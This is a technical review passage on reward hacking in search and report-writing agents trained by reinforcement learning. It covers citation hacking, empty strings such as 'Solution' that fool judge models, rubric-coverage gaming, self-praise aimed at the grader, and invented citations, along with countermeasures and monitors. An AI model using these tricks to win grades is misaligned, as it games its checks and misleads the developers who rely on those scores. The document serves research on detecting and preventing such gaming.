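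An experiment on a different task shows that agents can learn to exploit a reward that ignores precision. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7B model to call chemistry tools, with a reward for making the calls in a reference solution and no penalty for extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, against 3.15 in the reference solutions. Its recall was 98.25 per cent and its precision 19.70 per cent, and in 97 per cent of attempts it reached the call limit without answering. When the reward included a precision term, agents made about 3.1 calls per question and always answered within the limit. A search agent that attaches every source loses less than the chemistry agent did, because extra citations don't stop it from answering.

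*To Answer or to Abstain* calls this behaviour "citation hacking" and describes a reward meant to prevent it. A judge model scores how well the citations cover the answer's claims and gives a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. The training software then rescales each score within the group of rollouts, as GRPO does with a single reward. This rescaling can remove the effect of the penalty's size. If four of five rollouts have no penalty and the fifth has one, the fifth ends up 2 standard deviations below the mean whether its penalty was 0.25 or 1.

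The weights are another concern, because coverage has a weight of 3 and the answer's outcome has a weight of 2. Suppose that one rollout in a group of five is correct but cites poorly, another is wrong but cites well, and the other three do neither. Leaving the penalty aside, the wrong answer scores 3 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 5 and the correct one scores 2 × 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so training would reinforce the wrong answer more strongly.

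### What human raters could check

Developers faced these problems before anyone trained agents like Search-R1. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to browse the web and answer questions with references. The model collected references with a quoting command that worked only if the quoted text appeared on the open page, so it couldn't cite a source it had invented or hadn't retrieved.

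Contractors compared pairs of answers and marked how well the references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and the contractors didn't have to research whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the contractors' overall preferences, so support affected the reward only if it influenced those preferences. Pairs of contractors agreed on the preferred answer 73 per cent of the time.

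Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true, and quoted an unreliable source.

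The WebGPT paper also describes an exploit that would pass checks that a cited source exists, was retrieved and supports the claim. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create the reference it needed. According to the paper, reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever stumbled on it. WebGPT could not do this because it could only search and follow links.

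GopherCite, the 280-billion-parameter system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives an answer followed by a quotation. While the model is quoting, the software lets it reproduce only text from the documents it received. Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

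Menick and colleagues showed raters correct answers paired with quotations. The raters approved 3.5 per cent when the quotations were random sentences from the right article and 83.5 per cent when a person had chosen the evidence. This suggests that the raters checked the quotations, and that human review of this kind catches most unsupportive sources.

Menick and colleagues showed their reward model each quotation without the rest of the document, because users would see the same. The reward model therefore doesn't catch quotations taken out of context. For example, a page might read "Fan sites often claim that she was born in Kentwood, Louisiana, but she was born in McComb, Mississippi." Quoting only the words "she was born in Kentwood, Louisiana" would be exact but would support a wrong answer. Menick and colleagues warn that their models can select misleading evidence even from authoritative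 sources. Like Nakano and colleagues, they suggest debate as a remedy, in which models present evidence for and against a claim.

The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The ELI5 questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| Model | NQ | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 46.3 |

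Reinforcement learning added about 10 points on both sets. Each test had only about 120 questions, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals extended more than 7 points either way. When the system generated 64 answers and used the one that the reward model scored highest, the supervised version reached 80.0 per cent on NQ and the reinforcement-learning version reached 74.8 per cent.

Menick and colleagues state that they make no attempt to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer. The model writes its answer before picking a quotation, so it can cite a source it did not use. The answer may still depend on the documents, which the model has already read, but a rater who sees only the answer and the quotation can't tell whether it does.

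### Citation rewards for long reports

Deep-research agents are search agents that write long, cited reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B agent of this kind, first on example rollouts from GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning. The main reward was a score against rubrics that a language model wrote from search results and updated during training. Smaller rewards covered format, searching and citations, and the citation reward was active only for the first 650 steps.

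The next table shows the agent's scores on four report-writing benchmarks. Citation precision and recall matter most in SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature.

| Stage of training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
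| Final agent | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

During the first 1,000 steps, SQAv2 rose by 13.5 points and the other benchmarks by 1.1 to 4.1. After that, SQAv2 rose by 2.5 points and the others by 5.3 to 10.6. We would expect this if the citation reward improved citations early on. But many of the training questions were also about scientific literature, which could explain the early gain equally well.

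Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the rubrics. They split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the branches performed comparably. This suggests that the agent doesn't need the citation reward later in training. The reward may still have mattered earlier, because both branches kept whatever the agent had learned before the split.

They also point to verbatim copying of retrieved text as a way to maximise citation precision. To counter this, they let the rubric writer add a negative item when it sees copying in the rollouts, but they don't report how often this happened.

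*MCite-RL* (2026) gives a clearer comparison, for an agent that answers questions from images and cites a region of an image. Its citation rewards raised citation precision from 20.56 to 36.05 per cent, which is still low.

One of those rewards is the area shared by the cited and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover together. If the evidence fills 5 per cent of a page, citing the whole page earns 0.05, whereas a reward for including the evidence would give 1. When the developers removed this reward, the cited regions grew too large, which is similar to attaching every source to a text answer.

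A report can also earn citation credit for facts unrelated to its conclusion. The method in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for each hop of a multi-hop question when the agent names the right intermediate entity and supports it with a correct citation. Without a further check that the evidence connects to the final answer, agents earned credit for irrelevant entities. For example, an agent could identify Britney Spears, cite a good source for her, and then answer "Houston", which that source does not support.

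### Citations that follow the wording

An agent trained only on its final answer has no incentive to cite the right source, because a correct answer earns full reward even with the wrong one. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested what such agents' citations depend on. In its main example, the model could already answer the question, received a passage that supported its answer, and cited that passage. When four words from the passage were moved into a cartoon's plot summary, the model cited that summary instead.

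The citation therefore identified a page containing the answer's wording, but not necessarily the page the answer came from. A reader who opened the cited page would find the right words and probably trust the citation. The citation would also pass a check for valid identifiers and a check for support that relied on matching words.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* tested three search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Two were indistinguishable from their base models, and R-Search was slightly worse. R-Search has a reward for its evidence, but that reward scores a second model's answer and doesn't check citations. The test used fixed passages, so reinforcement learning might still have an effect when agents run their own searches. The paper also had no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute R-Search's small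 decline to its reward.

### Invented citations in models without search

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied invented sources in language models that had no search tools. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study covers 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model at different points in training. They come from three open model families, two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, with four checkpoints each:

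- the base model, trained only to predict text
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers
- the model after preference optimisation, which favours the better-rated of two answers
- the final release

Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in total. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third obscure but real ones, and a third sources that didn't exist. A program looked up every citation in public databases, and a judge model with web search reviewed any that this lookup didn't confirm.

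On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent for final releases. This is partly because base models cite sources less often. Between 5 and 21 per cent of their answers contained a citation, compared with 76 to 84 per cent for the final releases.

Asking for at least two citations lowered the rate of answers with invented citations from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent in base models, but raised it from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent in models with any further training. The two changes differ by 47.8 points. In the further-trained models, the rate was also 28.4 points higher than with a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

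The number of citations explains some of the difference. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, so if each citation has an independent 30 per cent chance of being invented, an answer with two has a 51 per cent chance of counting as fabricated. When Naboulsi repeated the analysis with 15 checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, and adjusting for the number of citations reduced the corresponding odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three added checkpoints, invented more citations when asked for them, so the fall doesn't occur in all base models.

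Naboulsi argues that a careless reward could favour citing sources that do not support the claim, and tested this with a preference model that saw only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. The model preferred the final OLMo 2 release to its base model in 86 per cent of pairs. This fell to 52 per cent when both answers had the same number of citations, so the model was rewarding quantity. Half of its training examples came from models with further training, and Naboulsi seems to have trained it to distinguish these from base-model answers. If so, its preference reflects how the two groups write, and doesn't show what human raters or an actual reward model would choose.

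Two other results count against reward hacking as the main explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure sources, where models would have the strongest incentive to invent references, but it didn't rise significantly more steeply there than on well-known ones. Most of the increase in fabrication came during supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to hack. The odds of an invented citation were about 10 times the base model's after that stage and about 17 times after the later stages. Models may have learned to comply when someone asks for sources, even if they can't supply real ones.

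Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changes a reward during training. It also doesn't measure whether any reward rose, which the working test for reward hacking requires. The rates are uncertain too. In a sample hand-labelled by one person, the scoring process caught about 78 per cent of the invented citations, and about 22 per cent of the citations it flagged were false alarms.

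The models had no search engine, so the results apply only to invented sources and don't show how an agent cites passages it has retrieved. An agent can't invent a source in this way if its software accepts only the numbers of retrieved passages. Retrieval alone doesn't remove the risk for agents that write their references freely. Naboulsi cites a finding that commercial legal research tools, which search a database before answering, hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

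## Writing what the judge model likes

Many developers use a judge model to compute the reward because string-matching rules reject correct answers that are reworded and can't grade long reports. But judge models make systematic errors too, and training can teach an agent to exploit them.

For a short question, the judge usually compares the agent's answer with the gold answer, and for a report it scores the text against a rubric. In DR Tulu, the report-writing agent from Shao and colleagues, the judge gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each rubric item. Items that describe faults have negative weights, which lower the score but don't count towards the maximum.

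### When a higher grade isn't a better answer

Judge-pleasing is writing that raises the grade without making the answer more correct or more useful. An agent might write at greater length, sound more confident, repeat the rubric's wording, or tell the grader that the answer is correct. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

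judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge model's score that depends on features irrelevant to quality, and noise is random error. An agent is exploiting the judge's bias if training raises the bias part of its score while the true quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

Nobody observes true quality directly, so it is hard to tell whether a higher grade reflects a better report. A longer report, for example, may get a higher grade because it covers more of the question, which is a real improvement. A developer can test the judge by changing a single feature, such as adding "This answer has been carefully verified" to a report, and grading it again. If the score rises, the judge has a bias that an agent could exploit. To find out whether an agent has exploited it, the developer needs an independent measure, such as a different judge or human raters.

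Suppose the task is to write a short profile of the singer behind the fragrance Curious. The rubric gives equal weight to naming the singer, giving her birthplace, describing the scent, and discussing the fragrance's sales. The table compares two answers under a lenient judge that checks only whether the answer addresses each topic.

| Answer | Score | Score with an extra item of weight −1 for false claims |
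|---|---|---|
| "Britney Spears, who was born in McComb, Mississippi" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Names Spears, says she was born in Jackson, and adds vague remarks on scent and sales | 1 | 0.75 |

The judge accepts any birthplace, but the answer with the wrong one would win even if the judge penalised the error, because the rubric gives more weight to covering topics than to avoiding mistakes. A better judge would catch the error but wouldn't fix the rubric's weighting.

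### Short strings that fool judges

A judge can accept an answer with no content even when it is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

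They then gave ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often, in percent, judges accepted them on one set, which contains factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | "Solution" | "Thought process:" | Average of ten strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.2 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
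| LLaMA3-70B | 69.6 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 59.6 | 73.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An agent that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly earns an average reward of 0.40. If the judge is Qwen2.5-72B, the agent can earn about 0.69 by writing "Solution" every time. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same string earns only 0.22, so it earns more reward than honest answers only on questions the agent gets right less than about a fifth of the time.

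Zhao and colleagues propose retraining the judge. They added 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded examples. Judges trained on this data accepted almost none of the ten strings on any of the five sets, although none of the strings appeared in the new examples. The 7B version still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped substantially, but asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help.

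The experiments did not involve search agents. MASKSEARCH used the same 72B Qwen model to reward a search agent, but with a much longer prompt, and its developers report no collapse into empty strings. The acceptance rates in the table therefore can't be applied to a search agent without testing the judge with the prompt its developers use.

### Which loopholes training finds

A judge may accept a string that the agent never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that GRPO can reinforce a loophole only if the agent sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product the loophole's exposure:

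exposure = responses per training step × how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step in their runs. If the model writes one pattern in 4 per cent of responses and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the pattern's exposure is 6.1 rewarded responses per step. If the model writes another pattern in only 1 per cent of responses and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, its exposure is 2.3. Lyu and colleagues predict that the model will exploit the first pattern earlier, although the judge is more likely to accept the second.

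They tested this with a 1.5B Qwen model on maths problems, not with a search agent. On its own, the model wrote one of their 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So they planted the patterns at different rates in the data for a short round of supervised training, then ran GRPO against seven judges.

The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The loophole it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the training examples, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

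All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems, so an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where judges accepted about two thirds of responses, the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Developers of search agents often choose hard questions, and this evidence suggests that those questions make a flawed judge easier to exploit.

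A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model being trained would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that graded 97.9 per cent of answers correctly with the model it was fine-tuned from, which graded 93.3 per cent correctly. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

Without the planted patterns, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps, so the study predicts which loophole a model will find first but doesn't show how often models find loopholes by themselves. A search agent writes much longer rollouts and may come across patterns outside the 14.

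### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues deliberately added bias to the reward so that they could measure it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two rubric-graded tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were specific words, a phrase of blessing, a set format and praise for the answer itself. They tracked the two scores separately, so they could see when the total rose but the rubric score did not.

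Neither task involved searching. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means good answers were more likely than bad ones to have the feature. The test score comes from a separate benchmark for each task.

| Feature and task | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Test score | Test score without the planted bias |
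|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing, health | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Specific words, health | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Specific words, instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the feature already occurred in good answers. GRPO probably reinforced the feature along with the rest of those answers, as it may have done with the repeated reasoning tags. Three features per task is a small sample, though.

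The untrained model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark. Training with a bias for blessings or specific words still improved its health score slightly, so the harm was mostly lost progress. Training with a bias for self-praise left the model below its untrained scores on both benchmarks.

The planted bias also gave every answer with the feature an extra half point. A real judge's bias may be smaller or less consistent. Wang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a model will exploit such a bias, but weaker evidence of how biased ordinary judges are.

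### When the rubric rewards coverage

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used real judges without planting anything. They trained a 7B Qwen model to answer medical and science questions without search tools, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

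| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 per cent | Rose from 63 to 75 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21 per cent, no upward trend | 19 to 28 per cent, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the model learned late in training was how to get credit that the panel would refuse. Both judges made the same kinds of error:

- The judge accepted an answer that met only part of an item, such as naming the singer when the item also asked for her birthplace (36.0 per cent of cases).
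- The judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it (34.6 per cent).
- The judge accepted a claim that was on the right topic but not the one required (29.4 per cent).

A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

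The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. After training, answers satisfied 42.5 per cent of the first kind, up from 27.6 per cent, but slightly fewer of the second kind. Answers also grew much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with reweighted rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setting only once.

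Judges without a rubric can also be biased, and a preference for short answers could explain some of their choices. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result for clinical questions. Training raised the rubric score, but without a rubric, a DeepSeek judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons and a GPT judge preferred it in nearly all.

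Writing longer text is the best-known way to please a judge, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. But a very short text can also exploit a rubric, and a length penalty would not catch it. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), which trains a model to write scientific abstracts, shows a one-sentence summary that scored 8 out of 8 because it touched on every field the judge checked.

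### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can't penalise a trick that its writer didn't anticipate. Shao and colleagues therefore add to DR Tulu's initial rubrics as the agent learns. At every training step, the rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads the agent's latest attempts and adds two kinds of item:

- Positive items reward useful information that an attempt found but the rubric lacked.
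- Negative items penalise bad habits that appear in the attempts, such as copying retrieved text.

The software then discards new items on which all attempts score the same and keeps those with the largest spread in scores. This reduces the amount of judging, but a negative item can separate attempts only while some in the group avoid the behavior it penalizes. Once every attempt copies text, for example, an item against copying gives them all the same penalty, and the software drops it. Keeping it wouldn't help, since GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. The rubric writer therefore has to identify an exploit while some attempts still avoid it.

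Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics by training for 500 steps from an early supervised version of the agent.

| Training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Rubrics written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
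| Rubrics written after searching | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

The rubrics written after searching did best on average, but even they clearly improved results only on SQAv2. In a longer experiment, adding the changing items raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the initial rubrics alone, and the gap grew during training. The positive items alone could have produced that gain, so it isn't direct evidence that the negative items stopped any exploit. The four benchmarks also use rubrics, so they might not show the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubric-free judges.

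Replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which Shao and colleagues built the agent, lowered the average score after 1,000 steps only from 59.6 to 58.3. The score before reinforcement learning was 53.9. This small drop seems to conflict with the damage that a weak judge did to the medical and science models. The results may differ because the DR Tulu rubrics kept changing, but the two projects also used different models, questions and tests.

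Shao and colleagues also observed that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark results. Training reward is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a checkpoint.

### Rufus-Air's search stage

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, one of which taught it to search the web. It gives unusual detail on how a judge reward went wrong in a search agent and what the team changed.

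The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the agent's final answer with the gold answer and gives a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for incomplete lists and descriptions. An early version of the reward also gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The agent learned to collect it by guessing without using any tools, so the developers removed the bonus. They also surrounded the judge with fixed rules:

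- The judge scores a rollout only if it contains an explicit final answer.
- The agent needs at least two successful tool calls to earn a positive reward.
- Malformed tool calls reduce the reward, by half in the worst case.
- A rollout that uses up its budget without answering gets −0.1.

The two-call rule, like a bonus for searching, encourages an agent that remembers the answer to run searches it doesn't use. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and look for such cases in the rollouts.

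They also reduced the problem by filtering the questions. They discarded every question that the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts without tools, which removed roughly a quarter. A question that the model can guess 10 per cent of the time still has a 43 per cent chance of getting through this filter. They then gave the model its tools and kept the questions it answered correctly one to three times in eight, leaving about 2,200.

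That second filter may disproportionately keep questions the judge misgraded, because the same judge decided which attempts were correct. Suppose the judge accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers at random. A question the model can never answer correctly would then have about a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once and staying in the training set. The remaining questions are also hard, and Lyu and colleagues saw models exploit judges on hard questions. Checking a sample of the accepted answers by hand would show how serious this is.

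Chang and colleagues also found that the judge didn't always give the same answer the same score. GRPO magnifies such disagreements just as it magnifies small bonuses. In a group of 16, a lone reward of 0.1 for a little partial credit gets an advantage of 3.75, the same as a lone reward of 1. The team therefore dropped the division by the standard deviation and subtracted only the group's mean:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

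Without the division, a lone reward of 1 gets an advantage of about 0.94 and a lone reward of 0.1 gets about 0.09, so a small grading error has a small effect. In a pair of runs that differed only in this setting, the agent trained without the division scored higher at every matched check on held-out questions, with scores of 55.8 to 64.8 per cent against 49.7 to 58.7 for the other. This is the clearest evidence for any single countermeasure in the recipe, although it comes from one pair of runs and only 200 held-out questions.

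The full search stage raised scores on three web-search benchmarks by 3.0 to 5.4 points. Chang and colleagues ran these tests with a stronger, independent judge and a search engine that the agent hadn't used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from learning what Qwen3-32B scores highly. The results don't show how much each of the fixed rules contributed.

### Why noise and bias need different remedies

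Two judge models can score the same on an accuracy test before training but differ in how easily an agent can exploit them. Suppose judge A accepts a random 5 per cent of wrong answers, while judge B accepts a wrong answer only if it contains the phrase "after careful verification", which appears in 5 per cent of wrong answers before training. With judge A, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.05 however the agent words it, so there is nothing to exploit. With judge B, an agent that learns to include the phrase earns a reward of 1 on every question, even when its answer is wrong.

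If a judge's errors are independent, grading each answer four times and averaging the scores halves the typical error. Sampling more rollouts also helps, and removing GRPO's division limits the harm from the errors that remain. None of this makes judge B safer, because it will accept the phrase every time it grades the answer. Without the division, the exploit's advantage is smaller but still positive, so training still reinforces the exploit.

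Majority voting can make a judge's bias worse. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 69.2 per cent of the time, so if five votes were independent, the majority would accept it about 83 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, which accepted it 22.2 per cent of the time, the figure would fall to about 8 per cent. Real votes on the same question are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that majority voting was not a reliable defence and sometimes increased false acceptances.

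Developers have to change what the judge accepts to remove a bias. Retraining the judge worked well against the empty strings that Zhao and colleagues tested. Rejecting a known pattern by rule takes less work but blocks only that pattern. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern a model had exploited in an earlier run, the model exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later.

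Some developers check for an exact match first and run the judge model only if that fails. This saves money and ensures that an exact answer gets full credit. It doesn't stop agents from exploiting the judge, because their wrong answers fail the exact-match check and then go to the judge.

It is less clear whether binary scores are safer than graded scores. A binary score can't give a few hundredths of a point for style, so GRPO has fewer small rewards to magnify. But a borderline answer may then get 0 or 1 almost at random, which is a larger error than giving it 0.4 instead of 0.6. Chang and colleagues kept graded scores and changed the advantage formula, and they report no search-stage run with binary scores.

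A separate evaluation judge can reveal a bias that the agent has exploited if the judge doesn't share that bias, but it doesn't prevent either problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a judge from the same family as the training judge also preferred the untrained model, but by a smaller margin than judges from other families did. An evaluation judge should therefore come from a different family and, when the answers are reports, should also compare them without the training rubric.

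Developers can also watch the rollouts during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses and looks for habits that spread as the score rises. The agent could not see the separate rubric and bias scores. It detected the hacking in all six of their hacked runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each response separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a single answer that praises itself looks harmless unless most of the others contain the same sentence.
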